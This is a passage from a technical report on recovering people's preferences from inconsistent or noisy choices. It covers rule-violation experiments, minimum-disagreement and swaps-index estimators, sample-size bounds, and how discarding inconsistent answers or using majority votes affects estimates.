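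Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. But those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When faced with a conflict between their lottery choices and a rule they had adopted, participants changed the choices 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and left the conflict in place in just over a third of cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the rule implies, so their evidence of mistakes is the 47% of cases in which people changed their choices.

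### Preference or compliance

Participants might revise because they think the experimenter wants them to be consistent. The placebos show that students rarely change an answer just because someone asks about it, but they don't rule out this explanation, because a student who wanted to look consistent would also leave a consistent pair alone. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that telling students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another may have hinted at an error. They also used the same labels for matching options in different frames, which may have suggested that the answers should match.

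The control rules have a similar weakness. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 64.5% of participants adopted no control rule, so most people weren't agreeing to everything. But participants who guessed that the researchers approved of logical rules would also have adopted the standard rules and rejected their opposites. Benjamin and colleagues add that a simple rule can be appealing in the abstract, when nothing reminds people why they might want to break it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) objects more broadly that existing methods of confronting people with their violations all involve some "education" or "preaching".

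*Reconsidering mistakes*, a reanalysis by Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), shows that the result depends on the rule being tested. They asked whether people were more likely to correct violations of a standard rule than violations of its opposite. This comparison should filter out a general urge to obey whatever rule one has adopted. People were more likely to correct violations of the standard rule for transitivity and for the rule that a lottery chosen from three should also be chosen from any pair that includes it. There was no robust evidence of this pattern for the other four rules, including independence, which says that mixing the same third lottery into two others shouldn't change the choice between them.

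In a new experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the original findings for the rule about three lotteries, with smaller effects. For the other four rules, people may have rejected the rules or failed to see that they had broken them. The comparison may also have been too weak to detect a difference, since few people adopted the control rules.

Some evidence suggests that people who revise their choices are not merely complying. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Breig and Feldman let people revise risky choices without pointing out any contradiction. Participants' average score on an index of consistency with expected utility, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. In the Cornell experiment, students' choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time before reconsideration and 72.2% afterwards. If students had removed contradictions by changing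 answers at random, their choices would not have become more alike across sessions.

Pressure to be consistent also has more effect on whether people revise their choices than on which choice they keep. A student who makes two answers match only to please the researchers still has to pick one of them, and nothing in the procedure favored the riskier investment. The direction of revision is therefore better evidence of preference than the number of revisions. It is still not proof, because treating a reconsidered choice as closer to the person's aims is a normative assumption. Benjamin and colleagues state this assumption and suggest testing whether people's later decisions outside the laboratory follow their reconsidered choices.

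None of these experiments would have helped the customer with the smoothie, because she has no contradictions to reconsider. She needs the missing fact. Benjamin and colleagues mention a study in which Zhang and Abaluck supplied such a fact by helping people enrolled in Medicare drug plans find their cheapest available plan. Few wanted to switch, either because someone else had chosen their plan or because they were satisfied enough with it and feared that the new one might be worse in some way they hadn't anticipated. An analyst who calls the more expensive plan a mistake has to assume that this fear was unfounded.

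## Learning a preference from all the choices, errors included

Researchers can rarely ask people which of their choices were mistakes, but they can still keep every choice, errors included, and look for the preference that best fits them all. How close that preference comes to the chooser's own depends mostly on what kinds of errors people make and how many different preferences the researcher considers possible.

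### Learning from purchases without errors

Even for a buyer who never errs, explaining past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. Afriat's theorem provides a utility function that explains everything a consistent buyer has bought, but many other functions do too, and they imply different purchases at new prices. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, describe a 2006 result by Beigman and Vohra. If the analyst assumes only that the buyer always wants more, no method can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases. A finite number can be enough if her purchases don't change too sharply when prices change.

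Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) therefore study narrower families of utility functions. The simplest is linear utility, where every unit of a good adds the same amount of utility. If each good is in limited supply, a buyer with linear utility starts with the good that gives her the most utility per dollar, buys all of it, and moves on to the next. If she buys all the apples before any pears when an apple costs twice as much as a pear, an apple is worth at least two pears to her. If she buys the pears first when an apple costs three times as much, an apple is worth at most three pears. The analyst can then predict which fruit she will buy first unless the price ratio falls between two and three, and further purchases narrow this range.

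If the analyst treats each pair of goods separately, the number of purchases needed grows roughly with the square of the number of goods. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, show that it needs to grow only about in proportion to the number of goods, $d$. They prove that a sufficient number of purchases is

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

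With this many purchases, the analyst can be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the learned function will pick a bundle as good as the buyer's own on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of future budgets. The $O$ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. For 20 goods, 95% confidence and an error limit of 5%, it gives about 1,260 purchases before that factor, compared with about 72,000 for the pairwise method. Raising the confidence to 99.9% adds only 6% to the 1,260, but halving the error limit multiplies it by 2.4. No method can need far fewer purchases, because Balcan and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $d/\varepsilon$.

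Similar bounds exist for choices between two options. They replace $d$ with the VC dimension of the family of preferences, which is the largest number of questions an analyst could pick such that every combination of answers fits some preference in the family. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, calculate it for people choosing between payment plans over $T$ periods. If people may discount later payments in any decreasing pattern, the VC dimension is between $T-1$ and $T+1$. If they discount exponentially or hyperbolically, it grows only with the logarithm of $T$. An analyst who assumes one of these specific forms therefore needs far fewer choices, as long as the assumption is right.

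None of these bounds applies when new questions come from a different source than the past ones, as they would in a week when the price of apples triples.

Balcan and colleagues extend their results to buyers who sometimes depart from their utility function. If a buyer follows some linear utility function on 90% of budgets, then with enough data the learned function mispredicts at most 10% of her purchases, plus $\varepsilon$. This guarantee covers only her purchases. Because her true utility function also mispredicts 10% of them, the two functions could disagree on up to 20% of budgets, plus $\varepsilon$, however much data the analyst has. To reduce that disagreement, the analyst has to assume something about the errors.

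### The ranking that disagrees with the fewest choices

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, assume that a person is more likely to choose the better of two options than the worse. They estimate her preference as the one that disagrees with the fewest of her choices. The estimator is based on the Kemeny distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in different orders.

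Suppose someone chooses 100 times between each pair of three snacks, A, B and C. She chooses A over B 70 times, B over C 60 times, and C over A 55 times, so her majorities form a cycle. The ranking A, B, C disagrees with 30 + 40 + 55 = 125 of her choices. The ranking C, A, B disagrees with 135, and the other four disagree with at least 145. The estimate is therefore A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority. When every menu has two options, the Houtman-Maks index selects the same ranking.

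The method works because any wrong ranking differs from the true one on some pairs, and on each of those pairs her choices agree with the true ranking more often than not. If her noise rate is 20%, a ranking that reverses 5% of the pairs matches 20% of her choices on those pairs, while the true ranking matches 80%. Over all pairs, the wrong ranking matches 77% of her choices and the true ranking matches 80%. With enough choices, this difference is larger than the variation due to chance. The analyst doesn't need to know the noise rate, and it can vary from pair to pair.

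Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true preference as the number of choices grows, even when there are infinitely many options, such as all possible lotteries over a set of prizes. This requires some further conditions:

- The options in each question are independent random draws that can come from any part of the range of options.
- The person is almost never exactly indifferent between the two options in a question.
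- Her preference is locally strict. If she likes A at least as much as B, then tiny changes to the two options can make the first strictly better. This rules out whole regions of options that she considers equally good.
- The family of preferences that the analyst considers is closed, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the family can't converge to one outside it.

The last condition prevents a kind of overfitting. Suppose the options are amounts between 0 and 1, the person always prefers more, and no question offers exactly 0. Her choices also fit a preference that ranks 0 as high as 1, ranks last some tiny amount smaller than any she was offered, and prefers more from there on. As she answers more questions, the analyst can move the tiny amount closer to 0 and still fit every choice, so the estimate may always rank 0 as high as 1. Chambers and colleagues show that without restrictions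 on the family, estimates can fit every choice and still converge to complete indifference. Considering only preferences that satisfy expected utility solves this problem, as does assuming that people prefer more of every good and satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

Convergence doesn't tell the analyst how many choices are enough. For families with a finite VC dimension $V$, Chambers and colleagues also prove a bound for $n$ choices. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of choices that the estimate matches is below the share that the true preference matches by at most

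$$144\sqrt{\frac{3.39\,V}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For expected utility over lotteries with three prizes, $V$ is 2. At a noise rate of 20%, the formula requires about 158 million choices to guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 5% of pairs are in the wrong order. The number actually needed is probably far smaller, because the proof uses loose constants and covers every possible preference at once. About 300 choices are enough to tell the true ranking from one particular ranking that reverses 5% of the pairs.

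The bound is even less practical if the analyst wants accurate estimates of the prizes' utilities. With three prizes and noise rates that stay clearly below 50%, halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of choices by $2^{16}$, or about 65,000. If the noise rate approaches 50% at near-ties, as it does in the logit model, the factor is $2^{20}$, or about a million. These are upper bounds, so the estimate may converge much faster.

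### From a ranking to a utility function

Economists often want utilities as well as a ranking, for example to measure how averse to risk someone is. In expected utility theory, a person's choices between lotteries determine her utilities uniquely once the analyst fixes a zero and a unit. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that this uniqueness is not enough to recover the utilities from finite data, although theorists often assume it is.

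Suppose an analyst already knows someone's preference over lotteries with three prizes. After $k$ choices, he reports the utilities of the prizes as $1+1/k$, $1$ and $1-1/k$. Every report represents her preference correctly. But as $k$ grows, the utilities converge to 1, 1 and 1, which would mean she doesn't care which prize she gets. Chambers and colleagues give an example where this happens even though the analyst rescales the utilities to the same overall size each time.

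The solution is to fix the scale using something everyone ranks the same way. If the prizes are amounts of money, the analyst can set the utility of the smallest amount to 0 and that of the largest to 1. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the estimated preferences then converge to the true preference, the estimated utilities converge to the true utility. In several standard models of choice under uncertainty, the same is true of the estimates of the person's beliefs.

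They also prove a finite-sample bound for noisy choices between bundles of $d$ goods. They define the utility of a bundle as the number $t$ for which the person is indifferent between the bundle and $t$ units of every good. The analyst picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its largest error on any bundle is at most

$$\bar C\left(K\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/D},$$

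where $\bar C$ and $K$ are constants that don't depend on the number of choices or the person's preference. If there is a known limit on how quickly utility can change from one bundle to the next, $D$ equals $d$. If preferences are homothetic, $D$ is $2d$. With two goods, halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many choices in the first case and 256 times as many in the second.

This result requires noise rates to stay below some fixed level under 50% on every pair. The logit model violates that condition when two options are nearly tied. The earlier convergence result covers the logit model because it only requires that the better option be more likely to be chosen. Both results apply to choices between two options. For noisy purchases from a budget, Chambers and colleagues refer to Ugarte (2022).

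### Larger menus and the swaps index

On a menu with many options, choosing the second-best is a smaller error than choosing the worst. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, take this into account by counting how many better options the person passed over. Let $f(A,a)$ be the share of the record in which she faced menu $A$ and chose $a$. For a ranking $P$, the count is

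$$\sum_{(A,a)} f(A,a)\,\bigl|\{x\in A:\ x \text{ ranks above } a \text{ in } P\}\bigr|.$$

The swaps index is the smallest value of this sum over all rankings, and the ranking that achieves it is the estimate of her preference. If every menu has two options, she can pass over at most one better option in each, so the method gives the same ranking as the minimum-disagreement estimator.

On larger menus, the results can differ. Suppose someone chooses 100 times from A, B and C, taking A 60 times, B 30 and C 10. She also chooses 100 times from B and C, taking B 45 times and C 55. The table compares the two best-fitting rankings.

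| Ranking | Better options passed over: three-option menu | Better options passed over: two-option menu | Total | Choices that were not the best on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 + 2 × 10 = 50 | 55 | 105 | 95 |
| A, C, B | 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 | 45 | 115 | 85 |

The swaps index gives the ranking A, B, C. An analyst who only counts errors would choose A, C, B, because he ignores that she took B three times as often as C when she didn't take A from the larger menu.

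Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds the true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one in total across all menus that contain both. In the example, she chose B 75 times and C 65 times from menus that offered both, so the condition holds if her true ranking is A, B, C.

To see why the condition is enough, take any wrong ranking, which must have two neighboring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the count only when she chose one of the two from a menu that contained both. The exchange lowers the count by one each time she chose the better option and raises it by one each time she chose the worse. Since she chose the better one more often, the count falls. Repeating such exchanges eventually produces the true ranking, so no other ranking can have a lower count.

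Several common models of choice satisfy the condition. They include random utility models in which the errors for all options on a menu are independent and follow the same distribution, as in the logit model. Whenever a set of errors leads someone to choose the worse of two options, swapping the errors of those two options would lead them to choose the better one, so they choose the better one more often. The condition also holds if people usually pick their favorite but occasionally slip and pick something else at random, or if choosing precisely takes effort and they weigh that effort against the loss from a worse choice.

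These models guarantee the condition for choice probabilities. In a short record, someone can still choose the worse option more often by chance, and the theorem doesn't show how many choices are needed to make this unlikely.

Indices based on money don't have the same guarantee. Suppose someone chooses the better of two products 80% of the time. The better product is cheaper, so she could no longer afford it if her budget fell by 50%, while a 10% cut would rule out the worse one. Under the Varian index, the true ranking implies an average waste of 20% × 50% = 10% and the reverse ranking implies 80% × 10% = 8%, so the index favors the wrong ranking.

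### Inconsistent choices or the wrong family of utility functions

A utility function can fit badly because the person's choices are inconsistent, or because the analyst considered the wrong kind of function. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) developed a way to separate these two causes. As Chambers and colleagues describe it, the method fits a chosen family of utility functions by minimizing a monetary measure of waste, based on the Afriat and Varian indices. It then divides the remaining waste into a part due to inconsistency and a part due to the choice of family.

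Under the Varian index, the buyer who bought (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) has an average waste of 12.5%, and no utility function can explain her purchases with less waste. If the analyst allows only linear utility functions, the best one implies an average waste of 31.25%. The extra 18.75 percentage points come from assuming linearity. For the perfectly consistent buyer who bought (2, 8) and (8, 2) at the same prices, the best linear function implies an average waste of 12.5%. All of it comes from the assumption, because a buyer with linear utility would generally spend all her money on one good, and this buyer bought both.

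Without this separation, an analyst could mistake the second buyer for a careless one. The guarantee for buyers who sometimes depart from a linear utility function has the same limitation. The 10% of purchases that the best linear function mispredicts could be slips, or they could occur because the buyer's utility isn't linear, in which case more data won't reduce the error.

An alternative is to start with a broad family of preferences. Chambers and colleagues point out that an analyst can find out whether someone discounts the future exponentially without assuming it. If the person does, an estimate from a broader family will converge to a preference with exponential discounting. If the estimate converges to something else, the analyst can measure how far the person's preference is from the exponential model. The disadvantage is that estimation with a broader family generally requires more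 choices.

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) study how many purchases an analyst needs to detect that a buyer doesn't fit a model. They assume her purchases change smoothly with prices and income, and no faster than a known rate. They measure her distance from the model as the average difference between her purchases and those of the closest buyer who fits it.

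With enough purchases at randomly drawn prices, any smooth pattern of demand that fits the record must be close to the buyer's true demand. If her true demand is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every utility-maximizing demand, then none of those demands fits the record, and her purchases violate GARP. A buyer who maximizes utility always satisfies GARP. Checking GARP is therefore a test with known power, and it doesn't require Bronars's assumption that irrational buyers choose at random.

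With four goods, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of purchases that guarantees this power by more than 100. For a more practical picture, Gauthier and colleagues simulated buyers of four goods who maximized utility, then distorted their demand by varying amounts. To detect small distortions 90% of the time, the general test of utility maximization (GARP) needed large samples, while tests of expected utility and of homothetic preferences needed only modest ones. A record too short for a useful GARP test may therefore still be long enough to reject a more specific model.

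Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as mainly a theoretical foundation, because analysts rarely know how fast demand can change or how prices were drawn. Their main results also assume that the buyer always chooses the same bundle from the same budget. They argue that the results still hold if the recorded purchases contain measurement errors that average to zero. But such errors can make a consistent buyer's recorded purchases violate GARP, so an exact GARP test would sometimes reject her. A test that tolerates small violations, like the ones they develop for other restrictions on demand, seems better suited to such data.

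### Choices outside the guarantees

The minimum-disagreement estimator and the swaps index both converge on the wrong ranking if the person usually chooses the worse option, like the customer who underestimates the sugar in the smoothie.

Lopsided noise can also make the person choose the worse option more often. Both methods would rank tea first for the tea drinker who gets more utility from coffee on average. Random utility models with independent, identically distributed errors exclude this case because the difference between two such errors is always symmetric.

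The swaps index can misrank options for people who don't notice all of them, a case Apesteguia and Ballester single out. Suppose a shopper notices the best product 20% of the time and the second-best 90% of the time, independently, and buys the better of those she notices. She buys the best product on 20% of her visits and the second-best on 72%, so the index ranks the second-best first. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest a version of the index for such cases that treats options differently, for instance by giving more weight to choices of an option that people often overlook. Setting the weights requires some knowledge of what people notice.

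If a person has several preferences, there may be no single ranking to recover. The professor who meets her student at the nearest place has three rankings, and each disagrees with the same share of her choices. Which of the three best fits a finite record is a matter of chance, and more data will not change that.

The guarantees also assume that the questions a person faces don't depend on her earlier answers. A shop that recommends products based on past purchases violates this assumption, because a customer's early choices, including her errors, influence what she sees later. If she knows that the seller is learning from her purchases, she may deliberately choose against her preference, for instance by turning down something she wants so that the seller will lower the price. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that people may manipulate what an analyst learns,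 but they don't address the problem.

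## How discarding inconsistent choices changes the error guarantees

The estimators in the previous section keep every choice and rely on a large sample to outweigh the errors. Many analysts first discard inconsistent choices. This removes some errors but leaves fewer answers to estimate from, and a guarantee about the retained choices may not hold for the full set.

The calculations below without a cited source are original to this report. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that a person has one preference, each question offers two options, and noise affects each answer independently.

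### Asking twice and keeping agreements

The simplest filter asks each question twice and keeps it only if both answers are the same. If the noise rate is $\eta$, the share of questions kept, $r$, is the probability of agreement from the earlier formula. Both answers are wrong with probability $\eta^2$, which gives the noise rate among the retained questions, $\eta'$:

$$r=\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2,\qquad \eta'=\frac{\eta^2}{r}.$$

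At a noise rate of 20%, the filter keeps 68% of the questions, and only 5.9% of the answers to them are wrong.

This improvement depends on the person answering afresh the second time. Suppose that half of the time she remembers her first answer and repeats it. She is wrong both times on 12% of questions and right both times on 72%. The filter keeps 84% of the answers, and 14% of those are wrong. An analyst who doesn't know about her memory would estimate a noise rate of 8.8% from the 84% agreement rate and expect the filter to reduce it to 0.9%.

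### How much data random errors cost

Whether cleaner answers are worth the loss of data depends on how much harm the errors do. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out that harm for a learner choosing among a finite number $N$ of rules, one of which is correct. Questions come at random from a fixed source, and each answer is wrong with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest answers. If the rules are rankings, this method is the minimum-disagreement estimator.

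A ranking that puts a share $d$ of pairs in the wrong order disagrees with the correct answers on those pairs and with the incorrect answers on all the others. Its expected rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta)+(1-d)\eta=\eta+d(1-2\eta).$$

The true ranking disagrees at a rate of $\eta$. A ranking that exceeds the error limit $\varepsilon$ therefore disagrees with at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$ more of the answers. The number of answers needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Allowing for all $N$ rankings at once, a sufficient number for confidence $1-\delta$ is

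$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings. For an error limit of 5%, 95% confidence and a noise rate of 20%, the formula gives about 42,000 answers. Without errors, 362 would be enough. Much of the difference comes from the crude $\varepsilon^2$, which Laird later replaced with $\varepsilon$. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends his result to families of VC dimension $V$. The number of answers is then on the order of

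$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon(1-2\eta)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and a lower bound by Simon shows that this can't be improved much. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, raise the lower bound slightly for many natural families. They compare the information a learner needs about the correct rule with the information that each answer can carry.

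The factor $(1-2\eta)^2$ therefore measures how informative an answer is relative to an error-free one. At a noise rate of 20% it is 0.36, so 1,000 answers are roughly as informative as 360 error-free ones. At 45% it is 0.01.

### New questions or repeats

For retained questions, $1-2\eta'$ equals $(1-2\eta)/r$, so each is worth $(1-2\eta)^2/r^2$. But only a share $r$ of the questions survive, and each took two answers. The value per answer collected is

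$$\frac{r}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-2\eta)^2}{r^2}=\frac{(1-2\eta)^2}{2r}.$$

At a noise rate of 20%, the value per answer falls from 0.36 to 0.26. Suppose 1,000 answers to different questions are enough for some guarantee. With the filter, about 462 retained questions are enough, but the analyst has to ask 680 questions twice to get them, which takes 1,360 answers. Since $r$ is never below one half, the filter never raises the value per answer.

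| Noise rate | Questions kept | Noise rate among them | Answers needed, compared with asking each question once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 1.81 times as many |
| 10% | 82% | 1.2% | 1.64 times |
| 20% | 68% | 5.9% | 1.36 times |
| 30% | 58% | 15.5% | 1.16 times |
| 40% | 52% | 30.8% | 1.04 times |

New questions are therefore better than repeats if asking them takes no more time or money. Measuring information in bits leads to the same conclusion. At a noise rate of 20%, one answer provides at most 0.28 bits about which option the person prefers. Two answers to the same question provide at most 0.46 bits, or 0.23 per answer.

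If the analyst already has both answers to every question, discarding inconsistent pairs does not change the minimum-disagreement estimator's result. When two answers to a question differ, every ranking agrees with one and disagrees with the other. Dropping the pair lowers every ranking's disagreement count by one, so the same ranking still has the fewest disagreements.

Repeating questions can be worthwhile if new ones are expensive to prepare. If preparing a question costs as much as $c$ answers, asking twice and filtering is the better use of money when $c$ exceeds $(2r-1)/(1-r)$. This threshold is 1.1 answers at a noise rate of 20%, but 3.6 at 10%, because a single answer is already fairly reliable at the lower rate.

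Research on labeling images has reached similar conclusions. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove that, for their method, labeling many examples once each is better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly if the workers are good enough. Their experiments used simulated workers on two image collections and real workers on a third. They cite earlier research in which repeated labeling helped when worker quality was below some level, or in which its benefit depended on the relative cost of examples and labels.

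Choosing which questions to repeat can change the result. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes a method that selects examples for relabeling during training. At every noise level tested, it did at least as well as a standard method that only labeled new examples, and relabeling helped most when more than 20% of labels were wrong. The two methods also selected new examples differently, so relabeling may not explain the whole gain.

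A large supply of new comparisons may also be less useful than the formula implies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the training data of a reward model, which scores the outputs of an AI system, yielded almost no gain, although curated comparisons helped. The result isn't a test of asking twice, because people and AI models curated the data together. Still, the errors in such data may not be independent flips.

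### The questions that remain

If the noise rate is the same for every question, the filter drops questions at random, so a guarantee for the retained questions also holds for the full set. In the logit model, however, the filter drops near-ties most often. Two answers to the same question agree 50.5% of the time if the utility difference is 0.2 and 91% of the time if it is 3.

Suppose that 10% of questions are near-ties of this kind and the rest are clear. Near-ties then make up only 5.8% of the retained questions. A ranking that gets every near-tie wrong and every clear question right would have an error of 5.8% on the retained questions but 10% on all questions.

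There is a limit to this understatement, because even a perfect tie survives half of the time. Let $r_i$ be the chance of keeping question $i$, $\bar r$ the average share kept, and $W$ the set of questions that the learned ranking gets wrong. Then

$$\text{error on retained questions}=\frac{E[r_i\,1_{i\in W}]}{\bar r}\;\ge\;\frac{\tfrac12\,P(W)}{\bar r}.$$

The error over all questions is therefore at most $2\bar r$ times the error on the retained ones. It is also at least $\bar r$ times that error, since no $r_i$ exceeds 1. In the example, $\bar r$ is 0.87, so if the error on retained questions is at most 5%, the error on all questions is at most 8.7%.

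The limit weakens quickly as the filter requires more matching answers. A perfect tie survives a filter requiring $m$ unanimous answers with probability $2^{1-m}$, so the factor $2\bar r$ becomes $2^{m-1}\bar r$. With five answers it is $16\bar r$. An analyst who can estimate each question's chance of survival, $r_i$, could instead correct for the change by weighting each retained question by $1/r_i$. With two answers, no weight is above 2.

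When a person values two options almost equally, an error matters more for predicting their choice than for serving them. An evaluation that contains only strong preferences can't measure how well a method handles weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared two answers from an AI system and repeated 75 of the comparisons later. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on comparisons in which people had first called one answer much better.

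### Dropping whole people

Some filters drop a person's entire record, for instance if it violates GARP. The error on everyone is then at most the error on retained people multiplied by $\bar r$ and divided by the smallest chance that any person's record is kept. If some people always fail the test, that chance is zero, and no multiple of the error on retained people bounds the error on everyone.

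Suppose a filter keeps 80% of people and the learned ranking is wrong on 2% of their questions. For the people it dropped, the ranking could be right or wrong about everything, so the overall error could be from 1.6% to 21.6%. More data from the people it kept would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

A test that anyone could pass may still exclude almost everyone with a high noise rate. Suppose that people answer 20 questions twice and the filter keeps only those who never contradict themselves. Someone with a noise rate of 2% passes 45% of the time, while someone with a noise rate of 20% passes about once in 2,200 attempts. The people who pass then represent everyone only if careful and careless people want the same things. The pension records are a reason to doubt a similar assumption about consistent choosers. In the Dutch budget experiment, low-income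 and older participants scored lower for consistency, so a cut-off would remove more of them.

### Utilities fitted to agreements

The filter has a simple effect on a logit model. If the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{u(A)-u(B)}$, the odds of choosing A twice rather than B twice are the square of that:

$$\frac{P(A)^2}{P(B)^2}=e^{2(u(A)-u(B))}.$$

A logit model fitted only to pairs of matching answers doubles every utility difference. It fits the retained data perfectly, so a test of fit won't reveal the problem. If a person chooses A 80% of the time, the model predicts she will choose it 94% of the time. If the filter requires $m$ unanimous answers, it multiplies every difference by $m$.

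Doubling the utility differences preserves the ranking of options and the ratios between the differences, so an analyst who only wants to know which option a person prefers can ignore it. To predict how often the person will choose an option, the analyst should halve the fitted differences. This correction works only if the person's errors are independent and follow the logit model, and if every answer went through the filter.

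The filter also discards information that a logit model could use. Two conflicting answers suggest that the options are nearly tied, but the minimum-disagreement estimator does not use this evidence. Fisher information determines how precisely a large sample can estimate a quantity, here the utility difference. Near a tie, the matching answers contain almost all the Fisher information in both answers to every question. At a noise rate of 20% they contain only 47% of it, and at 5% only about a tenth.

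### Majority votes against all the answers

When answers to a question conflict, an analyst can replace them with the majority's answer rather than drop the question. This still discards the disagreement. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares this approach with using every answer.

In their model, $m$ people each give a yes-or-no answer about each of $n$ examples. A person's chance of saying yes depends on a weighted sum of the example's features. The weights are the same for everyone, though some people may answer more reliably than others. The model also covers choices between two options, if each feature is the difference between the options on one attribute and its weight is how much people value that attribute. One method fits a logit model to all $nm$ answers, and the other fits the same model to the $n$ majority votes.

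The direction of the fitted weights determines which option ranks higher, and their scale determines how often the model expects people to choose it. An inflated scale is therefore the same problem as doubled utilities. The table shows how the results change with the number of people per question, given normally distributed features and many questions.

| | All answers | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|
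| Logit model correct: variance of the direction | falls like $1/m$ | falls like $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Logit model correct: scale | correct | too large, growing like $\sqrt m$ |
| Logit model wrong: variance of the direction | stops falling as $m$ grows | falls like $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Logit model wrong: scale | off by a factor that doesn't grow with $m$ | too large, growing like $\sqrt m$ |

If the model is correct and the analyst uses all the answers, going from one answer per question to 16 divides the variance by 16. If the analyst uses only the vote on each question, the same increase divides it by only about 4, apart from constant factors. The gain is smaller because a vote among many people is almost certain to go one way unless the question is close. With $m$ answers per question, only questions whose choice probabilities lie within about $1/\sqrt m$ of 50% still provide information about the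 weights, and they make up about $1/\sqrt m$ of the sample.

The loss from voting therefore depends on how common near-ties are. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent $\beta$, defined so that the share of questions whose choice probability is within $\epsilon$ of 50% is proportional to $\epsilon^\beta$ when $\epsilon$ is small. The variance of the estimate from votes then scales as $m^{-(2-\beta)/2}$. If near-ties are very common, $\beta$ is close to 0 and votes do almost as well as all the answers. In the normal case $\beta$ is 1, which gives the rates in the table. If near-ties are so rare that $\beta$ exceeds 2, adding people makes the estimate from votes less stable, because the votes become almost perfectly predictable and many different weights fit them equally well.

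Cheng and colleagues prove that when answers follow the logit model, no method that uses only the votes can improve on these rates for estimating the direction. Recovering the scale from votes requires knowing how many people voted and how their errors depend on the options.

Votes are more robust because real errors may not follow the logit formula. If they don't, collecting more answers per question eventually stops helping an analyst who fits the formula to all of them, while an estimate based on votes keeps improving. The analyst can keep this robustness and still use all the answers by first estimating how errors depend on the options, or how reliable each person is. Cheng and colleagues prove that the variance again falls like $1/m$ if those first estimates become accurate in large samples.

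They tested the predictions on three sets of images:

- BlueBirds has 108 photographs of two similar species, each with 39 labels from online workers. Using all the labels gave fewer classification errors than using majority votes, and better estimates of how often workers would choose each species.
- CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. The methods hardly differed on the full set, because workers agreed unanimously on more than 80% of the images. On 441 images where at most 90% of workers agreed, using all the labels was better.
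- The third set had 60,000 images and simulated workers. Using all the labels again did best, ahead of majority votes and of two established methods that estimate how reliable each worker is. Those two methods did better if they passed on probabilities instead of a single label.

The third test favored using all the labels, because the simulated workers followed the model that Cheng and colleagues fitted. In the BlueBirds test, an error meant disagreeing with a worker, not misidentifying the bird, so the test doesn't show whether the workers shared a systematic mistake. None of the tests involved preferences, and people may value the features of two options differently even if they agree about what is in a photograph.

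### Groups with different preferences

When people have different preferences, discarding inconsistent choices gives more weight to those who answer most consistently. Suppose 60% of a group prefer A but choose it only 60% of the time, while the other 40% prefer B and choose it 95% of the time. A then receives 38% of all choices (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05), although most people prefer it.

Asking everyone twice and keeping only the answers that match makes this worse. People who prefer A give the same answer twice 52% of the time, and those who prefer B do so 90.5% of the time. In the whole group, 21.7% answer A both times and 45.7% answer B both times, so A's share of the retained choices falls to 32%. If the two answers come from different people chosen at random, as when a company keeps only comparisons on which two annotators agree, A's share falls to 27%.

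With two answers per person, the filter can exaggerate a majority but can't reverse it, because each discarded pair contains one A and one B. A stricter filter can reverse a majority. For example, if the people who prefer A choose it 85% of the time instead of 60%, A receives 53% of all choices. If the filter then keeps only people who give the same answer five times, A's share drops to 46%.

More answers can solve the problem if the analyst uses them to learn each person's preference and then counts how many people prefer each option. In the original example, each person would have to answer about 23 times before A came out ahead in a count of each person's majority answer. That is a lot for one question, but a model that combines a person's answers to related questions could reduce the number.

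### Mistakes that survive the filter

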